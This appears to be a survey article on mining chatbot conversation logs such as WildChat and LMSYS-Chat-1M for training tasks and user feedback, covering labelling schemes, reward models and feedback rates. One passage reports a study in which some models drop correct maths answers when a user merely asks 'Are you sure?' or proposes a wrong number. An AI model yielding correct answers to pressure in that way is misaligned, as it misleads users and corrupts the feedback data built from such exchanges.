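# Mining naturally occurring conversations for evaluable tasks and feedback

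## What does mining conversations for tasks and feedback involve?

When an AI chatbot answers a request, the user often writes back to point out a mistake, rephrase the request, say thanks, or move on to something else. The companies and research groups that run chatbots store these exchanges in interaction logs. The logs contain real requests, which can serve as tasks for testing or training a model, and users' reactions, which give some idea of whether a response was good. Developers of language models otherwise pay for both. Mining a log means finding these requests and reactions automatically in a collection too large for anyone to read.

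The usual alternative to mining conversations is to hire annotators. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it using annotators' rankings or scores of its responses. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, object that this labour is expensive and does not scale. Users' own reactions cost almost nothing to collect and come from people who wanted the answer, but they are messy because users didn't write them as training data.

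The idea predates ChatGPT. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot" for small talk. At each turn, a classifier estimated how satisfied the chatbot's conversation partner was, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, the system saved the partner's message as an example for the chatbot to imitate. If it was below 0.5, the chatbot apologised and asked "What should I have said instead?", and the system saved the answer as a second kind of training example. The researchers tested how often the chatbot could pick the right reply from 20 candidates. Adding 60,000 new examples of each kind to 20,000 examples of people talking to each other raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. When they started with 131,000 examples of people talking to each other, the gain was only 1.6 percentage points.

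The partners in that experiment were paid crowdworkers, who could be relied on to answer the chatbot's question, whereas ordinary users might not. Later work mostly looks for feedback that people give without being asked. Hashimoto and Sassano had already done this in 2018, when they used people's replies to spot a virtual assistant's mistakes, though they did not use the replies to improve the assistant.

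### The public logs

Commercial chatbot companies have the most conversations but seldom release them, so researchers have collected their own, usually by offering something free in exchange for the text.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a set of one million conversations from a free website where visitors could talk to 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors used about 210,000 internet addresses. Conversations averaged two requests each, and nearly half were with Vicuna-13B, from the model family the site offered by default. Part of the site was Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zheng and colleagues say most visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions,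 with adversarial and sexually explicit prompts concentrated early on.

Wenting Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT models, through the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to anyone who agreed to share the conversation. The version used in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, consider WildChat closer to real needs than LMSYS-Chat-1M, with longer conversations and more complex instructions. The two datasets also differ in subject matter. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both datasets, identifies a cluster of WildChat users who wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

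WildChat's users are still not typical. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared them with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. WildChat's mix of subjects and purposes was closest to that of Copilot's heaviest users. Thousands of the later WildChat prompts follow identical templates for jobs such as translation and appear to have been sent by a program, so Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything from September 2024 on. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so some of its "least active" users are probably heavy users who changed networks. This makes the comparison by activity level less reliable, but it can't explain the overall difference between the two populations.

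Two other collections also come up often. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, put existing public datasets into one format and added a browser extension through which people can donate their own chats. They wanted the collection to keep growing, whereas most open datasets stop at their release date. It has more than 2.3 million conversations with over 40 models, but it includes WildChat and Chatbot Arena data, so a finding that holds on both ShareLM and WildChat has not been confirmed on two independent datasets. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had published through share links. Users presumably don't choose at random which conversations to share. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses both ShareChat and WildChat, cautions that any contrast between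 them mixes the effects of collection method, geography and model version.

### One exchange and what it yields

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) defines a single interaction as a triple (x, y, o), where x is the conversation so far, including the latest request, y is the model's response, and o is the user's next message. A conversation yields one triple for each model response that the user replies to. The triples overlap because each history contains the one before it. The researchers obtained about 50,000 triples from 14,000 conversations in a curated part of WildChat.

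Suppose a user asks for code to read a data file. The model writes code that expects commas between the values, and the user replies, "No, it uses semicolons". The model fixes the code. The user then writes, "Thanks, now how do I plot it?" The model supplies plotting code, and the conversation stops.

This conversation has three responses but yields only two triples. In the first, x is the opening request, y is the comma code and o is the correction. In the second, x consists of the opening request, the comma code and the correction, y is the semicolon code and o is the message that begins with "Thanks". The plotting code has no o because the user didn't reply to it. The code may have worked, or the user may have given up.

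The opening request doesn't react to an earlier answer, so it gets no feedback label. "No, it uses semicolons" is a correction with negative polarity, and it includes the information needed for the repair. The last message combines positive feedback on the semicolon code ("Thanks") with a new request, so a scheme with one label per message has to drop one of the two. Feedback itself can also be mixed. Liu and colleagues found that 5 of 443 messages fit more than one feedback category, including one that praised an answer and then asked the model to continue from step 17. They settled such cases with a fixed order of priority.

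This exchange yields a judgement of y and a task instance. The judgement is that the comma code was bad and the semicolon code was good. A task instance is a self-contained request with the context needed to attempt it and a way to score the attempt. Here the task could be to write code that reads a semicolon-separated file, and the scorer could run the code on a sample file and check the resulting table. The correction contributes to both the judgement and the task, because it marks a failure and supplies a fact that the opening request left out. It is less clear whether the failure was the model's fault. The user had not mentioned semicolons, but a more careful model might have asked about the separator or written code to detect it from the file. The judgement establishes only that the response did not serve this user.

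Researchers have no settled name for this kind of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a message like "that's wrong" explicit feedback, because it refers directly to the response's quality, and use "implicit" for cases such as a user silently going on to the next question. Liu and colleagues use the same categories but call them all implicit, to contrast them with ratings requested from users. Kleine Buening and colleagues also say "implicit". *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) uses the word for signals such as whether the user replied and how long the conversation ran. It is safer to name feedback by its medium. Verbal feedback is in the words of a follow-up turn, while a behavioural signal is an action, such as copying an answer or leaving, from which somebody infers whether the user was satisfied.

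### From log to result

The work usually has six steps: filter the log, segment the conversations, label what each follow-up turn does, attach the label to a response, build a task or a reward, and train or test a model. An error at any step carries into the later ones.

Filtering removes material that cannot help. A conversation with one request and one response contains no user reaction to the response, and when Don-Yehiya and colleagues took these out of LMSYS-Chat-1M, 334,319 of the million conversations remained. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* kept the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, dropped immediate refusals and anything with an adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable tag, and sampled 100,000 from the rest. A filter can also remove a whole kind of case. Dropping one-exchange conversations excludes people who gave up after a useless answer as well as people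 who left satisfied after a perfect one.

Segmentation splits what is left into triples, which can leave out context that a triple needs. For example, "Now how do I plot it?" means very little without the code that read the file. In long conversations, Kleine Buening and colleagues keep only the last five messages of the history, which is a sensible way to limit length but can still remove what "it" refers to.

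Another language model now often does the labelling, using definitions of the categories (rephrasing, correcting, thanking and so on) to classify each conversation. Some of its errors are debatable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who wanted to know how a model worked, got a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The labelling model classified this as a request for something missing from the answer, but the human annotator had read it as a new question.

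A correct label can be attached to the wrong response. The "Thanks" in the example refers to the semicolon code, and a system that applies it to the whole conversation also rewards the comma code. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately spread credit beyond a single response. When a user gives positive feedback, the researchers also count as good any response within two turns that drew no clear reaction, provided the user's messages are close enough in meaning. This rule added about 12,310 positive examples. The researchers had checked the idea on 20 cases and it held in 90% of them, which is encouraging, but the sample is small for so many labels.

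Building the task or reward introduces different errors. If a task leaves out the semicolons, a model is marked wrong for a reasonable reading of the request. A reward can accurately reflect the user's opinion and still be wrong. Peng and colleagues found users complaining after a model had correctly refused a sensitive question, and a model trained on those negative labels learns not to refuse. They added a separate check for such cases, which corrected 572 of them.

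At the last step, a flawed test can make the result look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, two standard tests of language models. A model trained on this dataset may therefore have already seen some of the test questions.

### Measuring the labels

Precision and recall measure how well a system finds feedback. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of true items that the system extracts. During development, Hancock and colleagues detected unhappy users with a list of text patterns based on common expressions of dissatisfaction. The list had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.27. If the data contained 100 dissatisfied messages, the list would catch about 27, miss the other 73, and wrongly flag about 3 others that weren't dissatisfied. A classifier trained on 1,000 rated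 examples reached 0.84 on both measures.

Someone who has a million conversations and needs clean training data might still prefer the list of phrases. It is a poor choice for estimating how often users are dissatisfied, because it misses complaints worded in ways its compilers didn't think of, and those are not a random sample of all complaints.

Both measures need a set of correct answers, which normally means labels from people, and people disagree. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement after subtracting what chance alone would produce:

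κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and c is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own proportions. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 messages as feedback, and they agree on 94. By chance they would both say "feedback" 1% of the time and both say "no feedback" 81% of the time, so c is 0.82 and kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. The correction matters because feedback is a minority of messages in many samples. A labeller who marked no messages as feedback would agree with either of these two on 90 messages but have a kappa of zero.

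### From judgements to training

Developers can use judgements of responses to train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a score. They then use the scores to train another model. The standard training data are preference pairs, in which someone has preferred one response to another for the same request. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links the scores r₁ and r₂ of two responses to the probability that a person prefers the first:

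P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible.

The running example almost contains such a pair, with the semicolon code ranked above the comma code. But the model wrote the semicolon code after reading the correction, so the two responses followed different conversation histories. Placing both under the opening request gives a pair in the right format, but that request doesn't mention semicolons, so a reward model could learn from the pair to favour semicolons in general.

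Peng and colleagues grade each response instead of comparing pairs, from 1 for outright rejection to 4 for clear satisfaction. Their reward model estimates the probability that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is one plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 would give a score of 2.7. This method, ordinal regression, uses the order of the grades without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

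Three methods train the chatbot's own model without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce selected responses, such as those users praised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as a reference point. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single responses marked good or bad, and trains the model toward the good ones and away from the bad ones. This suits most logs, since users usually see and react to one response at a time.

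## Which dialogue acts carry feedback?

Before anyone can train on users' reactions, they have to decide which messages are reactions. Wording alone doesn't settle this, because people use a question like "Are you sure?" both to ask something and to tell someone that they are wrong. A dialogue act is what an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking, correcting or thanking. *ISO-Standard Domain-Independent Dialogue Act Tagging for Conversational Agents* (Mezza, Cervone and colleagues, 2018) traces the modern term back to the philosopher J. L. Austin. He distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker does with it, which he called an illocutionary act. John Searle, who developed Austin's theory, considered these acts the smallest units of linguistic communication.

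### Schemes for conversation in general

Computational linguists turned the theory into lists of labels for transcripts. One of the best known is DAMSL (Dialogue Act Markup in Several Layers), mainly because of the version made for Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which Americans discussed an assigned topic. Ribeiro, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos (2015) report in *The Influence of Context on Dialog Act Recognition* that eight linguistics students spent three months labelling 1,155 of the calls, which contain 223,606 segments. The full scheme allowed more than 200 combinations of labels. Its designers reduced them to 44 so that annotators would agree more often and each label would have more examples. Later researchers merged a few more, so papers give numbers from 41 to 44.

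The Switchboard labels cover opinions, several kinds of question, hedges and backchannels (the "uh-huh" of a listener who is still following). Each segment gets exactly one label, so, as Mezza and colleagues point out, an annotator can't record both that someone answered "no" and that they hadn't understood the question. The ICSI-MRDA collection has about 105,000 segments from recorded meetings, labelled with its own set of 55 tags. Separate tag sets like these make it hard to compare results or combine data.

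Harry Bunt and colleagues designed ISO 24617-2, an international standard they described in 2012, to replace the incompatible lists. It separates an act's communicative function, which is what the speaker is doing, such as asking, informing or correcting, from its dimension, which is the aspect of the conversation the act concerns. The nine dimensions are the task itself, two kinds of feedback, turn-taking, timing, the structure of the discussion, the speaker's editing of their own words, help with the other person's words, and social obligations such as greeting and thanking. Annotators label functional segments, which can be shorter than a message, and one segment can have functions in several dimensions.

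The two feedback dimensions have five functions of their own. Auto-feedback concerns how well the speaker has processed what the other person said, and can be positive ("I see") or negative ("What do you mean by a separator?"). Allo-feedback concerns how well the other person has processed what the speaker said, and can also be positive ("Yes, that's the file I meant") or negative ("No, I meant the other file"). It also includes feedback elicitation, in which the speaker checks whether the other person has followed ("Do you see what I mean?"). Processing covers paying attention to, hearing, understanding, evaluating and acting on an utterance. A judgement of quality belongs to evaluation, so it is only one part of what the standard means by feedback.

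This makes the ISO labels awkward for a developer who wants to know whether an answer was good. "I see" counts as positive feedback even if the answer the user understood was wrong. "Thanks" doesn't count as feedback, because ISO treats thanking as a social obligation. Mezza and colleagues kept feedback and social obligations separate when they converted five older collections to a simplified ISO scheme. About 32% of the Switchboard segments they converted were feedback, compared with 16 of 165 user segments (about 10%) in conversations with a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. The difference is probably due in part to backchannels, which listeners need to give on the telephone but not to a chatbot.

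*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) raises a different objection to dialogue-act schemes, which is that they can mark a message as a question but can't distinguish a question that seeks a fact from one that seeks code or a summary. Its own taxonomy, based on 1,193 conversations with chatbots, has 57 types of request in six broad groups. Feedback on an answer falls under "meta-conversation", a group that also includes giving the model a persona. The objection matters for building tasks, which requires knowing what the user wanted as well as how they reacted.

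### Schemes for conversations with a model

*Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback* (Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues, 2023) examines 1,200 dialogues from six collections, identifies 79 errors, and sorts people's replies to them into five types. People ignored the error and continued, repeated or rephrased their request, pointed out the error and corrected it, pointed it out without a correction ("You're wrong"), or asked for clarification ("Are you sure?"). The researchers expected rephrasings, corrections and clarification questions to provide useful text, but not "You're wrong", which doesn't help anyone write a better answer. "You're wrong" would still be very useful for labeling answers good or bad. The five types are also based largely on small talk, since 36 of the 67 sentences that revealed an error came from Hancock and colleagues' self-feeding chatbot.

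Don-Yehiya and colleagues adapted this list for LMSYS-Chat-1M. They wanted a simple set of categories that a reader could recognise from the text without much interpretation. They added positive feedback, which users often express in stock words such as "ty" or "great!". Complaints are more varied, so they divided negative feedback into four categories to avoid one vague definition:

- Make aware with correction: the user says what was wrong and how to fix it. The information about the fix can be used in training.
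- Make aware without correction: the user says only that the answer was wrong ("That's incorrect"). This is still a clear negative example.
- Repeat or rephrase: the user ignores the answer and asks again, as if the conversation were starting over. A developer can treat the attempts as separate conversations and pair the two answers for training, assuming that the later one is better.
- Ask for clarification: the user wants something that the answer should have included. The researchers place this between praise and complaint, because the answer was on the right track.

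They dropped "ignore and continue" because such a message contains no feedback. It is informative only if someone has already marked the previous answer as wrong, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has no such marks. The decision is reasonable, but it excludes a common reaction. In the 600 dialogues that Petrak and colleagues picked at random for a later count, people ignored 42 of 58 errors. The extracted data doesn't distinguish users who carry on after a mistake from those who carry on after a good answer.

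*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studies grounding, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other. It sorts messages from both the user and the model into three groups, including advancing and disambiguating acts. Advancing acts show that the conversation is working. They include the expected next turn, an acknowledgement ("I see") and a follow-up that seeks more information. Disambiguating acts deal with uncertainty and include clarifications and "overresponses", which contain more than the other party asked for.

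Addressing acts respond to a misunderstanding. In a repair, the user corrects it directly ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"). In a reformulation, the user says the same thing in other words. In a restart, the user leaves and, within 30 minutes, starts a new conversation with a repaired or reformulated request. The other schemes here have no label for restarts, which researchers can find only by comparing several conversations from the same user.

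*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides follow-up turns in WildChat into new requests, re-attempts with feedback, re-attempts without feedback, and positive feedback. The prompt gives the labelling model the user's first request and the current one, but not the response, so the model has to judge how the request has changed and can't check whether the response had already done what the user wanted.

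Peng and colleagues use five levels of satisfaction: rejection, correction of an error, neutral or unclear, positive engagement, and clear satisfaction. They later discard whatever remains in the neutral level and train their reward model on the other four. A follow-up question counts as positive engagement only if the user also expresses a positive feeling. "How does this apply to Y?" is neutral, but "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" is positive.

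Their prompt tells the labelling model to require strong evidence from the user's latest message and not to assume that people who continue are satisfied. If the message is unclear, however, the model may assess the response itself, marking a high-quality one as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. Such a label reflects the labelling model's judgement rather than the user's, and readers can't tell from the single label stored with each response whose judgement it reflects.

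The table applies the schemes to the conversation about reading a data file. None of the papers discusses this conversation, so the labels are based on the papers' definitions, and some are debatable.

| Scheme | Labels | "No, it uses semicolons" | "Thanks, now how do I plot it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 24617-2 | Functions within nine dimensions | Correction (task), perhaps also negative allo-feedback | Thanking (social obligations) and a question (task) |
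| Petrak and colleagues | Five replies to an error | Make aware with correction | None, because the semicolon code was right |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Four negative categories, one positive | Make aware with correction | Positive feedback, for "Thanks" only |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Advancing, disambiguating and addressing acts | Repair | Follow-up |
| Jin and colleagues | Four types of follow-up turn | Re-attempt with feedback | New request or positive feedback |
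| Peng and colleagues | Five levels of satisfaction | Correction of an error | Positive engagement or clear satisfaction |

### Where the schemes disagree

All five chatbot schemes label the semicolon message as a sign that something went wrong, but they differ on the message that combines thanks with a new request. Jin and colleagues allow only one label per message, so either the thanks or the request goes unlabeled. Under the scheme of Peng and colleagues, the message resembles examples of both positive engagement ("That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?") and clear satisfaction ("Thanks, this solves it"), and the choice between them changes the training grade from 3 to 4. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoid the problem by extracting a span of text, so they can take only "Thanks".

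When a message fits more than one negative label, Liu and colleagues keep the one that contains the most information. They rank a correction first, followed by a complaint without a correction, a clarification question and a rephrasing. The order doesn't include positive feedback because they state that positive and negative labels never overlap. But they also describe one example, praise joined to a request to continue, as both positive and negative, so their rules don't cover it.

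Labeling the reaction and the request separately would be simpler. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. "Thanks, now how do I plot it?" would get one label for explicit positive feedback and another for the kind of help the user wants. This is close to the ISO idea of separate dimensions. The paper also has a label for requests to continue, which may mean only that the answer was incomplete.

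Almost every scheme defines clarification differently. For Shaikh and colleagues, it resolves an ambiguity ("What did you mean by that?"). For Petrak and colleagues, it includes doubt about whether the answer is right ("Are you sure?"). Don-Yehiya and colleagues told their human annotator to look for requests for something missing, such as "Can you provide a code solution for this?", but their prompt for the labelling model kept the "Are you sure?" example and didn't mention missing content. This difference may explain some of the disagreements between the annotator and the model.

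Liu and colleagues concluded that five of the seven user acts in the grounding study by Shaikh and colleagues match categories of feedback. The exceptions are next turns and follow-ups. Much of the early disagreement among the grounding study's annotators was about whether a message was a clarification or a follow-up, which can decide whether the message counts as feedback.

Added requirements are even harder to classify. Shaikh and colleagues give "Can you make it longer?" as an example of a follow-up, which they count as a sign that the conversation is going well. Liu and colleagues treat a similar message, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", as a sign that the answer did not fully satisfy the user. Jin and colleagues would probably call both messages re-attempts with feedback, since they give that label to "give me 20 more make them creative", written by someone who had received 20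 themes for a summer camp. Under the rules of Peng and colleagues, a bare request for a longer story is neutral unless the labelling model uses the fallback.

Any of these readings may be right, depending on what the user originally asked for. A user who asks for axis labels is pointing out an error if the original request included them, but is adding a requirement if they thought of labels only after seeing the plot. In one conversation reported by Jin and colleagues, a user asked for a 2,000-word essay and then complained, "i said 2000 + word". The user had never said "2000+", but the complaint was still justified because the essay had about 9,400 characters, or roughly 1,500 words. The labelling model couldn't check the essay's length because its prompt didn't include the essay.

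In a more doubtful case from the same paper, a user asks about the cultural significance of wearing a hood in a fictional world, and then how different social classes there see it. Jin and colleagues label the second message a re-attempt with feedback because it reveals a perspective the user values, but most readers would probably call it a new question. The label matters because one of their training methods revises the first answer in light of the follow-up and teaches the model to prefer the revision. Here the model would learn to answer a question before anyone has asked it, which Shaikh and colleagues would call an overresponse.

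The schemes also classify rephrasings differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count them as negative feedback, while Shaikh and colleagues count them as a response to misunderstanding. Jin and colleagues separate them by how much the request has changed. An identical request is a re-attempt without feedback, a refined one is a re-attempt with feedback, and a substantially different one is a new request. Adding the word "Best" to a request for prompts didn't count as feedback, because it didn't indicate what the model should improve.

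When the summer-camp user later wrote only "give me 20 more", the researchers also labeled this a re-attempt without feedback. But someone who asks for 20 more ideas may have liked the earlier ones. Repetition can even be a sign of success. Shaikh and colleagues note that people sometimes repeat part of what the other person said to show that they understood it.

### Do categories help a model find feedback?

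To test whether their categories were necessary, Don-Yehiya and colleagues reran the extraction with the same open model, Mixtral-8x7B, but removed the categories from the prompt. They instructed the model to find text that indicated how satisfied the user was and to rate that satisfaction from 1 to 5. None of the 693 spans it returned matched any of the 101 pieces of feedback that the researchers had found by hand. It often extracted the user's opening request, such as an instruction to write a toy database, which can't be feedback because it comes before any answer.

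The researchers concluded that a detailed taxonomy helps. The result supports this, but the new prompt also left out the example phrases and the statement that feedback comes after something the assistant wrote. That statement might have prevented the mistake with opening requests. Peng and colleagues give their labelling model the previous request, the response and the user's latest message in separate fields, so it is always clear which message to judge. In a preliminary study, they used only three categories (negative, neutral and positive), with definitions and examples, and the positive and negative labels were mostly right when checked by hand. Their model was also newer and larger. Clear instructions about what to judge may therefore matter more than fine distinctions between types of complaint.

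Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried a prompt with only two categories, positive feedback and rephrasing, which they expected to be easier to tell apart. Half of the extracted positive feedback was correct. For rephrasing, 43% of the extracted spans were real feedback, the same share as with all five categories, but only 17% were also in the right category. The model also produced labels that were not in the prompt, including "Asking for Assistance" and "Ask for Examples", possibly because the prompt had no suitable label for other kinds of reaction. For example, a user who points out a mistake without rephrasing is giving feedback, but the only choices were "rephrase", "positive" and "no feedback".

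### What a complaint can establish

Developers might want to learn from a complaint whether the response was wrong, what would fix it, and whether other users would complain about the same thing. They can rarely learn all three from a single category.

A complaint doesn't prove that the response was wrong. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) takes the term "repair" from conversation analysis, where people can repair anything they treat as a problem, even something correct. A repair has a source of trouble, a signal that something is wrong, and a solution. Conversation analysts call "No, it uses semicolons" a third-position repair, because the user spoke first, the model misunderstood, and the user then corrected it.

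Lachenmaier and colleagues tested how five models react to such signals. After each answer to a maths problem, right or wrong, a script asked "Are you sure?", asked the same question about the specific answer, or suggested another number ("Shouldn't it be 36?"). None of the solvable problems had 36 as its answer. DeepSeek's model kept only 56.6% of its correct answers to solvable problems after "Are you sure?", and Mistral's kept 63.1% after the suggestion of 36. GPT-4o kept more than 99% after each of the three questions.

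If the model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, the exchange would look in a log like a user's correction followed by a successful repair. A preference pair built from it would rank the wrong answer above the right one. Real users' objections are presumably better founded than this script's, but they use the same words.

It is easier to tell whether a message contains a fix, because the fix has to be in the text. Corrections and added requirements contain one, even if the original response was a reasonable attempt, but "You're wrong" and repeated requests don't. The fix can be wrong too, like the suggestion of 36.

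It is harder to know whether a complaint would hold for other users. "You calculated the last step wrong", if true, holds for everyone who asks the same question, whereas "Make it longer" depends on the user's preference. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. About 50% preferred expansive answers, 36% preferred concise ones, and 14% had no clear preference. A model trained on every request for more detail would become worse for the users who prefer concise answers. Users differed less on tone, with 84.5% preferring a serious style and 4.9% a casual one.

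Peng and colleagues tried to remove personal preferences from one of their test sets. Two of the researchers read about 1,000 examples, looking for negative feedback that reflected the user's taste rather than a poor response, and dropped any example that either flagged. They kept 948. About half of the examples were negative, so roughly one complaint in ten was a matter of taste. The share is probably higher among all follow-up turns, because the researchers had already discarded neutral messages, and a polite request for a longer answer would often be neutral.

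Some complaints hold only under a condition, and none of the labels in the table includes that condition. For example, "No, it uses semicolons" applies to everyone with that kind of file but to no one else.

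## How often do users give feedback?

Estimates range from 18% to 92% of follow-up turns, and both figures come from WildChat. The researchers defined feedback and chose conversations differently, and they did not all count the same thing.

| Source | Log | What they counted | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 223 conversations, labelled by hand | 35% of conversations |
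| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | WildChat | 1,000 conversations, labelled by a model | 49% of conversations |
| Peng and colleagues | WildChat | 10,000 follow-up turns, labelled by a model | 18% of turns |
| Jin and colleagues | WildChat | Follow-up turns across the log, labelled by a model | 45% of turns |
| Liu and colleagues | WildChat | 179 follow-up turns, labelled by hand | 92% of turns |
| Liu and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 148 follow-up turns, labelled by hand | 72% of turns |

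Jin and colleagues report percentages of all user messages, including opening requests, so the 45% has to be calculated. Re-attempts with feedback make up 26.51% of messages, re-attempts without feedback 4.77%, and praise 1.25%, for a total of 32.53%. Follow-up turns are 72.93% of messages, and 32.53 divided by 72.93 is about 45%.

### Counting conversations or messages

Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had a follow-up turn and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. Of the 223 conversations left, 77 contained feedback. These 77 had 101 cases of feedback in total: 37 repeated or rephrased requests, 24 requests for clarification, 18 complaints with a correction, 13 complaints without one, and 9 positive comments.

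A rate per conversation is usually higher than a rate per message, because a conversation counts if even one message contains feedback. The shares reported by Jin and colleagues imply an average of 2.7 follow-up turns per conversation. If 18% of follow-up turns contained feedback, distributed at random, about 41% of conversations of that length would contain some. Real feedback is probably concentrated in certain conversations, which would lower that percentage. The 18% for WildChat messages and the 35% for LMSYS conversations could therefore reflect similar behaviour.

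Both figures leave out people who never wrote back. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their automatic extractor on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, it flagged feedback in 115,312 conversations, which is 34.5% of the conversations with a follow-up turn but only 11.5% of the full million. The 34.5% matches the rate in the hand-labelled sample, but partly by luck, since the extractor missed many real cases and flagged many false ones. Among the first 1,000 conversations with a follow-up turn, it flagged 45.4%. The hand-labelled sample came from that same early part of the dataset, where feedback may be unusually common.

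### Three figures for WildChat

Peng and colleagues define feedback most narrowly. Their model labelled 17% of follow-up turns as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. They then read 200 of the turns and found that 14% of the neutral ones were follow-up questions related to the previous answer. Counting these as feedback would raise the total from 18% to about 29%.

Jin and colleagues count any message that refines the original request as feedback, and they also count plain repetitions. The repetitions account for 6.5 of their 45 percentage points. Peng and colleagues would class many of these messages as neutral, so the difference in definition could explain most of the gap between 18% and 45%.

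The 92% is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues sampled 34 WildChat conversations at random and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-up turns. These conversations averaged 5.3 follow-up turns, about twice the average implied by Jin and colleagues' figures. But length can't be the main reason, because 30 of the 34 second messages already contained feedback. The labelling guidelines don't explain it either. Liu and colleagues took them from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, and when they relabelled LMSYS conversations that the earlier team had marked, they found 106 cases, close to the earlier team's count of about 100.

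Selection also strongly affects the feedback rate in those LMSYS conversations. Liu and colleagues reused only the 74 conversations already known to contain feedback. These had 148 follow-up turns, so one case of feedback per conversation would give a rate of 50%. The original sample had 149 other usable conversations, each with at least one follow-up turn. Including them gives at least 297 turns for the 101 original cases of feedback, or a rate of at most 34%, less than half of the 72% in the table.

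The paper's totals are also inconsistent. Its counts by turn, plus one opening request per conversation, give 213 messages for WildChat and 222 for LMSYS, but the table lists 206 and 227. The table's totals add up to 433, while the text refers to 443 annotated turns. These discrepancies would not change the percentages much.

There is a larger discrepancy in the paper's test of an automatic labeller on the same conversations. The labeller found 70.49% of the negative turns, which corresponds to 43 out of 61. Its other scores imply 7 positive and 228 neutral turns, so only 23% of turns contain feedback. But the counts by turn give 83% for the two logs together (271 of 327), and a separate table for the same labeller, which only distinguishes feedback from no feedback, implies 84%. Until someone recounts the released labels to find out which is right, the 92% is not a safe estimate for WildChat.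 The 18% is a reasonable figure for clear approval or complaint, and the 45% for anything that revises or repeats a request.

### Why later messages contain more feedback

In the LMSYS conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled, the share of messages with feedback rose from 43 of 74 at the second turn to 24 of 25 at the fifth turn or later. In WildChat it rose from 88% to 99%. These counts have the problems just described, but Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger sample, where 83.15% of messages after the fifth turn were re-attempts with feedback.

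Their method probably exaggerates the increase, because it compares every message with the opening request. If someone spends ten messages editing an essay, each message may get the same label, even if it only asks for the next change they had planned. Conversely, if a user changes the subject and then complains about an answer on the new subject, the complaint may count as a new request.

Even with perfect labels, the share would probably rise as conversations go on, because users who got what they wanted tend to leave. Suppose 100 people start a conversation, half with easy tasks and half with hard ones. The model disappoints people 20% of the time on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones. Disappointed people always complain, while satisfied people are equally likely to ask for something else or leave. After the first answer, 75 people write back and 50 of them (67%) complain. Only 39 people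 send a fifth message, and 31 of them (80%) complain. The model hasn't gotten worse, but most of the people with easy tasks have left. Even the 67% overstates how often the model disappoints people, since its first answer disappointed only half of them.

In *MonitrLLM* (2026), people reported whether their own conversations had failed. They reported failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-up prompts and 12.0% of those with a single request. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns, compared with 3.12 for successful ones, and the difference remained when the researchers capped the length of very long conversations. Since 61.5% of conversations had a follow-up, these rates imply that about a fifth of failures occurred in conversations without one, where mining verbal feedback can't find them.

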